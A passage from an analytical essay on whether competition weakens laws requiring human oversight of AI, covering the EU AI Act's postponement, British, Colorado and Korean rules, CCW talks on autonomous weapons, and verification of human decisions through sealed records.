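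Even a reviewer who doesn't make decisions more accurate might be worth keeping, because someone has to answer for them. But it can be unfair to hold people responsible for what they can't control. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone", coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. A manager who approves 600 deals a day could easily end up in that position.

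A court can also hold the firm's owners responsible without requiring anyone to approve each deal. The owners chose the system and kept the savings, so they have the power and the money to improve it. A builder who wants compensation is more likely to get it from a solvent owner than from a manager who approved the deal. Responsibility is a stronger reason to keep a human reviewer where someone is entitled to an explanation, as when a court sends a defendant to prison.

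The power to stop a system is a better reason to keep people in business decisions. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. No person could have approved each of those orders, but someone who understood the fault and shut the software down within five minutes might have saved much of the money.

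An AI that is right in 999 cases out of 1,000 can still repeat the same mistake in every case if one bad input affects all its decisions. Suppose a wrong entry in a price list makes a building supplier lose $100 on each of the 600 deals its AI closes in an eight-hour day. A manager who notices within an hour and stops the system limits the loss to $7,500 instead of $60,000. On other days customers don't have to wait for the manager, so a rival that does without one saves the salary but gains little else.

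This arrangement should therefore survive competition better than approval of every deal. It works only if the manager has real authority. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its access to other systems or make it redo its work, and give those people enough time and training to do so.

Stopping a system is too late if the bank cannot recover a payment or a fault does its damage in seconds. Someone has to approve decisions with these risks beforehand. If only 10 of the supplier's 600 daily deals were that serious, its manager could spend 48 minutes on each instead of 48 seconds, and a faster rival would have an advantage on only those 10.

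## Whether governments weaken oversight laws to compete

A government that fears losing business to countries with weaker rules may weaken its own. Suppose it requires banks to have a person review every loan application that an AI rejects, and one bank needs 50 reviewers at $60,000 each, or $3 million a year. If moving the work abroad would cost $6 million, the bank would recover that in two years, so a threat to leave would be believable. If the bank needs only five reviewers, the same move would take 20 years to pay off, and the government can ignore the threat.

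A race to the bottom can happen only if a rule costs businesses enough to matter and they can relocate or lose customers to foreign rivals. Governments must also respond to one another. If each relaxes its rules for its own reasons, the rules may end up equally weak everywhere, but a treaty to stop governments competing would not have prevented it.

### Labour, pollution and car exhausts

Some of the best evidence of a race concerns workers' rights. *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) used data on 135 countries over 17 years to test whether other countries' standards influence a country's own. When standards fell elsewhere, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves. For example, a government can keep its trade union law but stop sending inspectors. An earlier version of the study,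 *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), found the same link among 148 developing countries.

These results show that countries' standards move together, but they do not establish that countries are weakening them to compete. The same pattern would appear if countries were copying each other's improvements. A shared cause, such as a world recession, could also push many governments in the same direction at once, and statistical methods can only partly rule that out.

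*Racing to the Bottom?* (2001), by David Wheeler, then an economist at the World Bank, found no race to the bottom in air pollution. It looked at China, Brazil and Mexico, the developing countries that received the most foreign investment. If they had been relaxing their rules to attract it, the air in their big cities should have become dirtier, but it became cleaner. Wheeler's explanation was that pollution control costs most firms little, that people demand cleaner air as they get richer, and that many multinationals keep to rich countries' standards wherever they operate. However, trends in three countries cannot show whether the air would have improved faster without competition.

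In economic theory, competition between countries can weaken or strengthen standards. In Im and McLaren's model from *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, trade makes countries richer, and richer countries choose stricter standards than they would without trade. But once a country is trading, additional competitors can lower or raise its standards, depending on which countries they are.

Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California limited car exhaust more strictly than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met its limits to keep selling in its large market. Once they had paid for cleaner engines, they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide. This effect requires a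 large market with strict rules and a capable regulator, customers who will not move away to escape the rules, and a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in several. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America*, large American technology companies adopted it as their global standard instead of running separate systems.

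A company can escape a labour law by moving its factory, because the law applies where the factory is. Moving does not help it escape an exhaust limit, which applies where the buyer is. Rules on human oversight of AI can work either way. A rule on how a factory supervises its own AI applies where the factory is, so a company can escape it by moving. A European rule on loan decisions applies where the borrower is, but a bank can keep human reviewers for European applicants alone, so the rule may survive in Europe without spreading elsewhere.

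### How the EU postponed its duties

The human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act cover high-risk uses such as hiring, lending and evaluating school exams, as Euronews (2025) reported. On 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most of these duties were to begin, the European Commission proposed delaying them. In June 2026, the Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, agreed to a delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which enacted the delay, took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

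| High-risk AI | Original start | Commission's proposal | Start under the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for decisions such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or other compliance tools are ready, and by 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the tools are ready, and by 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

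The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to national authorities that were not yet in place. The record supports this. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). They published the first one, on quality management, only in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. Without these standards, a firm trying to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what a regulator would accept.

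But officials also wanted to make European companies more competitive. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, traces the proposal to a Commission plan to cut regulatory burdens. It quotes a report in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that excessive regulation could hinder EU companies "compared to other blocs". When the Council approved the law, Cyprus's deputy minister Marilena Raouna called it a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

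The delay itself does little for competitiveness if the Commission's figures are right. The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year in administrative costs. Even the higher figure is about a thousandth of one per cent of the EU's economic output. The estimates leave out any business that firms lose because human review slows them down, which is the cost that matters most to the argument from competition. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

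### What the EU cut and what it kept

The 2026 law did not change the articles of the AI Act that require human oversight. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who had wanted lighter duties, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and complains that Brussels only gave itself more time. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that wanted the original rules, says in *The AI Omnibus* that the same law weakens key safeguards.

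AlgorithmWatch has a point, because the delay exempts some systems indefinitely. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a CV-screening system in November 2027 could still sell new copies of the same version in 2030, and private employers could use them without meeting the Act's oversight duties. Under the old timetable, the exemption would have covered only systems on the market before August 2026. Public authorities must comply by August 2030. Many private exemptions may be short because software usually changes often, but the exemption gives sellers a reason to avoid major redesigns.

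The law also narrows which products count as high-risk. An AI component that merely makes a machine more convenient or efficient now counts only if its failure would endanger health or safety. Industrial machinery moves to a separate law, which the Commission must amend by August 2028 to include matching requirements. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission can remove some of the AI Act's duties, including human oversight, where another EU law protects people at least as well. Whether these changes reduce oversight depends on rules the Commission has not yet written.

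In another case, legislators kept a requirement that the Commission wanted to drop. Under the AI Act, if a company decides that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the high-risk list, it must enter the system in a public database. Campaigners objected to the Commission's proposal, and the final law only reduced the details companies must provide. Inspectors can therefore still use the database to look for companies that have wrongly excused themselves from human oversight.

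### Who pressed for the delay

European companies and American technology firms both lobbied for changes. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) says the trade association had led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, asked for fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 instead of dates that depended on the standards, and the final law used the dates it asked for. They were already the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so this does not prove that CCIA Europe's lobbying caused the change. But fixed dates fit the official explanation less well, because the duties will now start on those dates even if the standards are still missing, and no earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

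The digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over a third more than two years earlier, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, a paper from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, cites the group's report and adds that some governments, including those of Poland and Denmark, favoured deregulation anyway.

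The American government applied pressure too. *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that the proposal did not go far enough, and that relief from American tariffs on steel and aluminium would depend on further digital reforms. The Commission had already published its proposal by then, so Lutnick's demand cannot have caused it, though earlier threats might have. In the Parliament's debate, the Greens and the Left accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

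A tariff threat hurts unrelated industries, such as steel, whereas a race to the bottom draws business away from the regulated ones. Trager and colleagues proposed using trade penalties against countries without AI rules, but Lutnick was using the same tool against a country that had them. A treaty on human oversight would have to withstand such pressure from any large economy outside it.

### Britain's change to automated decisions

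Britain has gone further than the EU in loosening limits on fully automated decisions. Under the GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, an organisation could fully automate a decision with serious effects on someone, such as refusing a loan, only if the person explicitly consented, a contract made the decision necessary, or the law specifically authorised it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed that starting point. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to fully automate most such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them contest the decision and ask for human intervention. The old limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The change reduces human oversight. If a lender automates 10,000 refusals and 200 applicants ask for human review, a person may never look at the other 9,800.

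Ministers presented the Act mainly as a way to raise growth, and estimated that it would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. Competitiveness was a concern from the start. In 2021, a government task force on how Britain could use its freedom from EU law recommended scrapping the limits on automated decisions because they made it costly and impractical to use AI for routine work. The government consulted on this, met strong opposition and decided to keep a right to human review. The reform does not look like a response to another country's weaker law, since the rule Britain wanted to improve on was the EU's stricter one.

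British companies receive personal data from the EU easily because the European Commission accepts that British law protects it adequately. The Commission could withdraw that approval, so the large EU market limits how far Britain can loosen its rules. That did not prevent this change, and the Commission renewed its approval in December 2025, after Britain had passed the new Act.

### Washington and Colorado

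American officials have appealed to foreign competition most openly. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025. A week later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes this, argues that China is not the unregulated rival that such statements suggest. Baidu waited about six months to release its chatbot ERNIE Bot while Chinese regulators completed a compulsory security assessment. Neither Biden's order nor the Chinese assessment was mainly about keeping people involved in everyday decisions, so this example shows how officials argue about AI rules in general.

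In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, citing the race with foreign adversaries and the burden of complying with 50 sets of rules. The order singled out Colorado's law, but only a court or a legislature can overturn it.

A national government that overrides its states' oversight laws ends any race between the states to weaken them, but it can replace those laws with a low standard or none at all. A treaty could have the same defect if the governments that write it mostly want to protect their own industries.

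Colorado's original 2024 act required companies to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI and, where feasible, to let people appeal to a human. Governor Jared Polis signed it but expressed reservations about its effect on the technology industry. The state later delayed its start from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, after months of legal and political pressure, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

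Many people in the technology industry had warned that the old act would make companies avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Such a threat is more believable against Colorado, with about six million people, than against the EU, with 450 million. But companies can make this threat without intending to act on it, and the lawsuit and the federal government's opposition would have given the state reason to retreat even if no company had planned to leave.

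Colorado's new AI law drops much of the 2024 law it replaced but keeps a right to human review. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes it as focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. People who receive an unfavourable decision can in some cases ask for a person to reconsider it, but many industries are exempt and individuals cannot sue, as *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, points out.

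The lobbying continued in October 2026, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to postpone the duties until at least twelve months after the state publishes its final rules. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the state had not estimated the rules' cost. As a fallback, Crenshaw suggested phasing the duties in, with human review among the first to take effect. That is surprising if human review is the duty businesses most want to escape. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules at about the same time. As of 20 November, the law was still due to start on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

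### Places that added duties

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's. They implement a part of the state's privacy law that Zweifel-Keegan describes as having been little more than a placeholder. If fear of losing AI companies determines how states write these laws, California should be among the first to weaken its rules, because it has more of those companies to lose than any other state. But it also has a market of about 39 million people, which few companies would abandon.

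South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to provide human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in medical care, hiring and lending. The government wants South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers and intended the same act to support the industry, so it evidently did not think an oversight duty would ruin its chances.

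The Korean duty is weak in practice, however. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), less than a year's pay for an average Korean employee. A company that cut ten reviewers would save money even after paying the fine, though bad publicity or the risk of a government order to stop using the system might still deter it.

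### Race, lobbying or repair

If governments were racing to loosen their rules, each should do so soon after a rival does, and mostly where companies can credibly leave. The order of events in Europe does not fit this well. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" on 8 November 2024, more than two months before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. They were worried that Europe's economy had grown more slowly than America's for years. Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) attributes the Commission's change of course largely to a fear of missing out on AI. A government can have that fear when no rival has changed its laws, and might have it even if every country had the same rules.

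The need to repair the law explains much of the EU's delay, since the standards were missing. It does not explain the narrower definition of high-risk products or the exemption for systems sold during the extra sixteen months, and it explains little of what Britain did. Lobbying fits more of the record. Companies asked for delays and narrower duties in both Brussels and Colorado, and got many of them. They would have wanted cheaper rules even without foreign rivals, but foreign competition was an argument that ministers were ready to accept.

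Changes to the text of the laws may also understate how much oversight has weakened. Davies and Vadlamannati found a stronger link in enforcement than in the laws themselves, and several governments have kept a duty of human oversight while postponing penalties for ignoring it. Colorado's attorney general, for example, plans to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Regulators often start gently with any new law, so whether they impose penalties after the grace periods end will be better evidence of weakened oversight.

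The record so far best supports the explanation that companies cited competition in ordinary lobbying and that the EU was also repairing a law that was not ready to apply. It does not show governments cutting human oversight because other governments had done so. A binding international rule would weaken the argument that foreign rivals face lighter duties, but companies would still object to the cost, and the standards would still be late.

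## What a binding rule would say and how it could be checked

The EU made human oversight a legal duty in 2024, but by late 2026 its standards bodies had not finished explaining to firms how to comply. A treaty that only told its members to keep people in charge would also leave compliance undefined, and each government could interpret it in whatever way cost its own firms least. The drafters would have to settle which decisions need a person, what that person must be able to do, and when a decision is too urgent to wait for one.

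A binding rule could draw on five existing texts. Two were written to be binding. One is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and the other is a convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The remaining three are the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons that a CCW expert group adopted in September 2026, the ICRC's 2021 proposals for a weapons treaty, and a code for autonomous ships from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

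### Which decisions need a person

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, but the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention also excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Neither text covers the decisions where a few seconds' delay could do the most damage.

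Governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working for those authorities. For all other companies, they may either impose the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". One member could require its banks to have a person review refused loans while another only published voluntary guidance, and both could claim to comply. The convention would then give banks in the stricter country no added protection from foreign competition.

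The CCW group first had to define an autonomous weapon. Its report describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this leaves important questions open. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the parts to be "functionally integrated". A missile battery can fire without data from a weather station, so the earlier wording probably excluded the station. The new wording might include it, along with any sensor or program in a network that can help to pick a target. The parts that make up the weapon could then change from one strike to the next.

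On the last day of the talks, the group's chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. A gun that can fire by itself therefore appears to count even if its crew approves every shot. The chair also distinguished a type of target from a particular group of targets that officers have picked out. Drones released to attack any tank in a ten-kilometre square would count as autonomous weapons because they choose among the tanks, but drones sent after one column of tanks that an officer has identified apparently would not.

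The ICRC's proposals depend more on the target. They would ban autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only certain kinds of object, such as military equipment, and only within limits on area, duration and scale. An officer can apply these limits without knowing much about software, but a weapon that attacks vehicles will still kill the people inside them.

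None of the five texts would require the two building suppliers to keep their managers, and a treaty need not do so either. It should concentrate on decisions whose harm falls mostly on outsiders, especially if the harm can't be undone, as with an air strike.

### What the person must know and be able to stop

Article 14 sets out the most detailed requirements. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that they may trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. A separate article requires employers, banks and other users to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

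These duties mostly concern what a person is able to do. A bank could comply by giving a trained employee the power to reverse any loan decision, without requiring them to look at each one. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

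The IMO's work on ships focuses more on responsibility. One of its working groups agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene when necessary. This would prevent an owner from blaming the software for a collision. But a master responsible for forty ships at once could give each one little attention, so the number of ships per master matters as much as the requirement to have one.

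States in the CCW talks argued over whether to write "human judgement and control", as a June 2026 draft did, or "control and human judgement", as the final report does. Portugal, Pakistan and others had opposed the second wording because it could let a machine exercise the control. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, while control means being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or calling off an attack. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza had control in this sense but exercised very little judgement.

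The final report also lost several safeguards. A South Korean magazine article, 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), compared it with the June draft and found that these had gone:

- a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what a weapon does
- a ban on using a weapon if its effects cannot be foreseen and limited as the laws of war require
- a limit on how many attacks a weapon may carry out by itself
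- a new legal review after changes to how a weapon finds or attacks targets

Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "explain" and "trace" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that engineers already used them, and offered definitions. Turkey objected that nobody could expect a learning system to be absolutely predictable. Pakistan agreed, but said the system still had to be predictable. Israel argued that the laws of war require a reasonable estimate of the harm based on the information available, not advance knowledge of a weapon's effects. The United States thought the draft's ban on unforeseeable effects repeated another paragraph. Austria answered that the ban had been in the draft for a long time without objection.

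한겨레21 also says the deletions included a rule against changing a weapon's targets or mission limits without human approval. Some version may have survived, because Turkey was still stating its understanding of a paragraph on mission limits a few hours before the group adopted the report. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the chair later told members that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

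| Text | Legal force | What it covers | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk civilian uses | Understand the system, be able to override and stop it |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify it | Public authorities, and private firms as each government decides | "Adequate" oversight, with no explicit requirement that a person provide it |
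| CCW group's elements | None | Lethal autonomous weapons | Exercise control and human judgement |
| ICRC proposals | None | Autonomous weapons | Supervise, intervene in time and switch off |
| IMO code | Voluntary at first | Autonomous ships | Take responsibility as master, be able to intervene |

### How much time review takes

A person needs time to use any of these powers, and neither Article 14 nor the Council of Europe's convention sets a minimum. Suppose a treaty required a trained person to spend at least three minutes on every loan decision. A lender whose AI makes 1,200 decisions a day would then need 60 hours of review a day, or eight people working 7.5-hour shifts.

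| Decisions a day | Hours of review | Reviewers | Yearly pay at $60,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 60 | 8 | $480,000 |
| 12,000 | 600 | 80 | $4.8 million |
| 120,000 | 6,000 | 800 | $48 million |

Over 250 working days a year, review costs $1.60 per decision, however many decisions the lender makes. Software usually gets cheaper per decision as a firm uses it more, so review's share of the lender's costs grows with volume. Suppose the AI costs 2 cents per decision and the lender earns $5 from each application before these costs. With review, it keeps $3.38. A rival that skips review keeps $4.98, so it could charge $1 less to attract the lender's customers and still earn more per application.

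The rival is also faster. If half of the 1,200 applications arrive between nine and eleven in the morning, eight reviewers can finish only 320 of those 600 by eleven. The last applicant waits another hour and three-quarters, unless the lender hires more reviewers, who would have little work in the afternoon.

Checking a sample is much cheaper. One reviewer can examine 150 of the 1,200 decisions for 20 cents per decision made. If a fault spoils 1 per cent of decisions, the sample has about a 78 per cent chance of including at least one spoiled decision on the first day, and a reviewer who recognises it can stop the system. But seven out of eight applicants get no review. A treaty could therefore allow sampling if it is meant to catch faulty systems, but not if it is meant to give every applicant a human decision.

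### Decisions that cannot wait

An anti-ship missile that flies at one kilometre per second and appears on radar 20 kilometres away will reach the ship in 20 seconds, long before a three-minute review could finish. Any rule that navies are likely to accept must therefore let a ship defend itself without approval for each shot.

A person can still decide beforehand when, where and at what kinds of object the system may fire, then watch it and switch it off if necessary. Turkey read the CCW elements this way, as allowing a weapon to protect itself within limits a person has already authorised and not requiring constant direct control.

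Such an exception would be hard to keep narrow. A government could call almost any launcher defensive, and one that shoots down missiles may also be able to shoot down aircraft. The treaty could limit the exception to incoming missiles, shells and drones near a ship or base, but the system would still have to distinguish these from aircraft. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after mistaking it for a missile. Requiring a person to renew permission after a set number of shots, a limit that was dropped from the CCW draft, would at least stop the system from repeating such a mistake indefinitely.

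Few urgent business decisions need such an exception, because most can be reversed. A bank's software can block a suspicious card payment in a fraction of a second, and an employee can release it an hour later. The treaty could allow later review for decisions like this and require prior approval only for those that a later review could not correct.

### What shipping shows about membership and penalties

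Shipping is a useful comparison because an owner can choose which country's rules to follow. A company in Hamburg can register its ship in Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands, whose combined fleets make up more than two-fifths of the world's shipping capacity. The country of registration, called the flag state, sets the minimum crew within broad international rules and earns fees from every ship it attracts.

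Suppose one country requires an officer on the bridge of every autonomous ship registered there, and another allows one person ashore to watch ten ships. Owners on the same route would have a strong reason to register in the second country, and the first would lose fees until it relaxed its rule. If the argument from competition is right, the same would happen with AI, although banks usually find it harder to change regulators than shipowners do to change flags.

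Governments have kept this competition within limits by agreeing on common safety rules and enforcing them in port. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, members must not treat ships from non-member countries more favourably than their own, so an owner gains little by registering in a country that has not joined. The treaty took effect only after 25 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage had joined.

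The tonnage condition matters because a count of countries may leave out the main competitors. A new CCW protocol needs only 20 states, and the Council of Europe's convention needs five, including three of the organisation's members, so either could take effect without any major AI power. But if a treaty names the states that must join, any one of them can block it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests named 44 and has never taken effect, because several of them have not ratified it. A treaty on AI could instead take effect once its members together hold, say, most of the world's advanced AI chips.

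The texts also differ on what happens to violators. Under the AI Act, a company that breaks the duties on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A lender with 120,000 decisions a day and a turnover of €1 billion would risk a fine of €30 million, less than a year's pay for the 800 reviewers in the example. Regulators can also order it to stop using the system, which may be the stronger deterrent. The Council of Europe's convention has no fines, and its members report to one another on what they have done. The CCW elements cover responsibility and accountability, but a state that ignored them would break no new obligation. Trade restrictions of the kind proposed for civilian AI would have to fill that gap.

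Port inspections would also become less useful for ships under the new code. An inspector can count the crew on an ordinary ship, but if the master of an autonomous ship works ashore, perhaps in a third country, the inspector has to trust someone else's account of the control room.

### Changing a rule that does not work

Drafters have a reason to make the rule easy to change, because there is evidence that human reviewers often miss a machine's errors or reverse its correct decisions. If trials found that human approval of loan decisions prevented no harm, members should be able to replace it with a more useful requirement, such as keeping someone ready to stop the system.

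Under the CCW, a single objection can block a change. By contrast, technical amendments to the ship safety treaty take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members object, or members with at least half of the world's shipping tonnage do. Governments can therefore update the rules without waiting for every parliament to approve them.

An easy procedure for changing a rule can also help members weaken it under competitive pressure. A government that wanted to drop human approval could fund a trial designed to show that approval was useless. One safeguard would be to require independent trials in several countries before members relax a duty, and to have them all relax it on the same day so that nobody gains by moving first.

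The IMO chose to gather experience before making its code compulsory. Under a 2025 timetable, the code was to start as voluntary guidance in 2026, and a mandatory version is due to take effect on 1 January 2032. That experience should produce better rules, but by 2032 owners will have had years to order ships and design control rooms around the voluntary code, and they may resist stricter requirements. A similar delay for military AI could do much more harm.

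### What the CCW members agreed in November 2026

The CCW's expert group met formally for 30 days over three years to work on its elements, which it had to agree on unanimously. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed a paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Switzerland and Austria called the remaining text a minimum basis for going further. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not fully reflect the group's progress but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

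A review conference of the CCW's 128 members in Geneva was to make the next decision. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the committee on new weapons, proposed fifteen days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028 to draft a protocol, which would be a binding addition to the CCW. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries from different regions wanted a draft a year earlier.

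European states wanted different things. Austria asked for a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", and Norway wanted a strong mandate for prohibitions and regulations. Belgium warned that failure would damage confidence in the CCW. Britain asked more cautiously for a way forward with broad support. Turkey said the expert group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

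The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Russia told the other members that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that people should control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also argued that the weapons could make it easier to obey the laws of war.

The conference ended on 21 November, a day late. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced it to cancel some formal meetings, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Members agreed to spend the next two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The decision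 leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Thöni said the talks should settle which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states may use under regulation.

Thöni called the agreement a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". The agreement commits Russia and the United States, which could have blocked it, to work on a text. But either country can still insist at the end that the text be voluntary, because every decision needs consensus. The CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003.

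Two figures from that autumn measure different kinds of support, one for negotiating an instrument and the other for making it binding. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The vote was open to all UN members, including those outside the CCW, and the quoted passage did not specify a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters of binding rules halfway through the conference. Neither figure measures how many states would accept a particular text.

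Some observers now want to negotiate in a forum outside the CCW where no state could veto the result. That might satisfy the moral argument for a treaty but not the argument based on competition, since the two largest nuclear powers would probably stay out.

Their opposition is also evidence about which game they are playing, because two countries in a prisoner's dilemma should want an enforceable agreement. Russia's claim that autonomous weapons have big advantages suggests that it may prefer a world where everyone has them, which would make the game closer to Deadlock. But a state that wanted mutual restraint might still oppose a treaty as a bargaining tactic, or because it thought its rivals could cheat undetected.

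### Why inspecting the machines proves little

Inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but they learn much less by looking at a drone. The same aircraft can wait for a pilot's order or attack by itself, depending on its software, and the army could change that software after the inspectors left.

To check a rule about how people use a weapon, inspectors need evidence of how it was used in practice. The software alone cannot show this, because a system that can fire by itself may still have an officer who approves every shot. Governments may also refuse to let inspectors read the software. Turkey said the CCW report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, and other arms producers would probably take the same view.

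Later research on verifying AI agreements has mostly dealt with a different problem. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the models they train, so that inspectors could check a company's account of its training. This might verify a limit on the size of new models, but it could not show whether a person approved what a finished model did. A model too small for anyone to think of restricting may also be good enough to guide a drone.

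### Sealed records of human decisions

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann (2013) proposed a more direct method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Each use of force would need an identifiable person responsible for it, and the army would record what that person saw and ordered. A computer would calculate a short code, called a hash, from the record. Changing even one pixel of a video produces a different hash, and nobody can practically construct another video with the same hash.

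The army would keep the record secret and give its hash to an international organisation. If another state later questioned a strike, the organisation could ask for the record and recalculate the hash. A match would prove that nobody had changed the record since the army first calculated the hash. Because the hash reveals nothing about the record's contents, the army would have to disclose only the records of strikes that the organisation asked about.

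Inspectors would need to open relatively few records. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes and 50 of the records contain no human decision. If inspectors choose 60 at random, they have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50.

That calculation assumes the army sealed a record of every strike. If it kept no record of the 50 automatic ones, the other 950 would all look compliant. Inspectors would need a separate count of strikes, perhaps from satellite images or the country that was attacked, to discover that some were missing. A hash also cannot prove that a record was true when the army made it. Software could use an officer's password, or an army could stage a video before sealing it.

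The traceability requirement that the CCW group dropped would have helped here. Nottingham's representative defined it as recording, keeping and being able to reconstruct what a weapon received, produced and did. Without such a duty, a state can tell an inspector that it has no record. The AI Act does better in one narrow area, requiring systems that identify people remotely to keep logs that name the people who confirmed each match.

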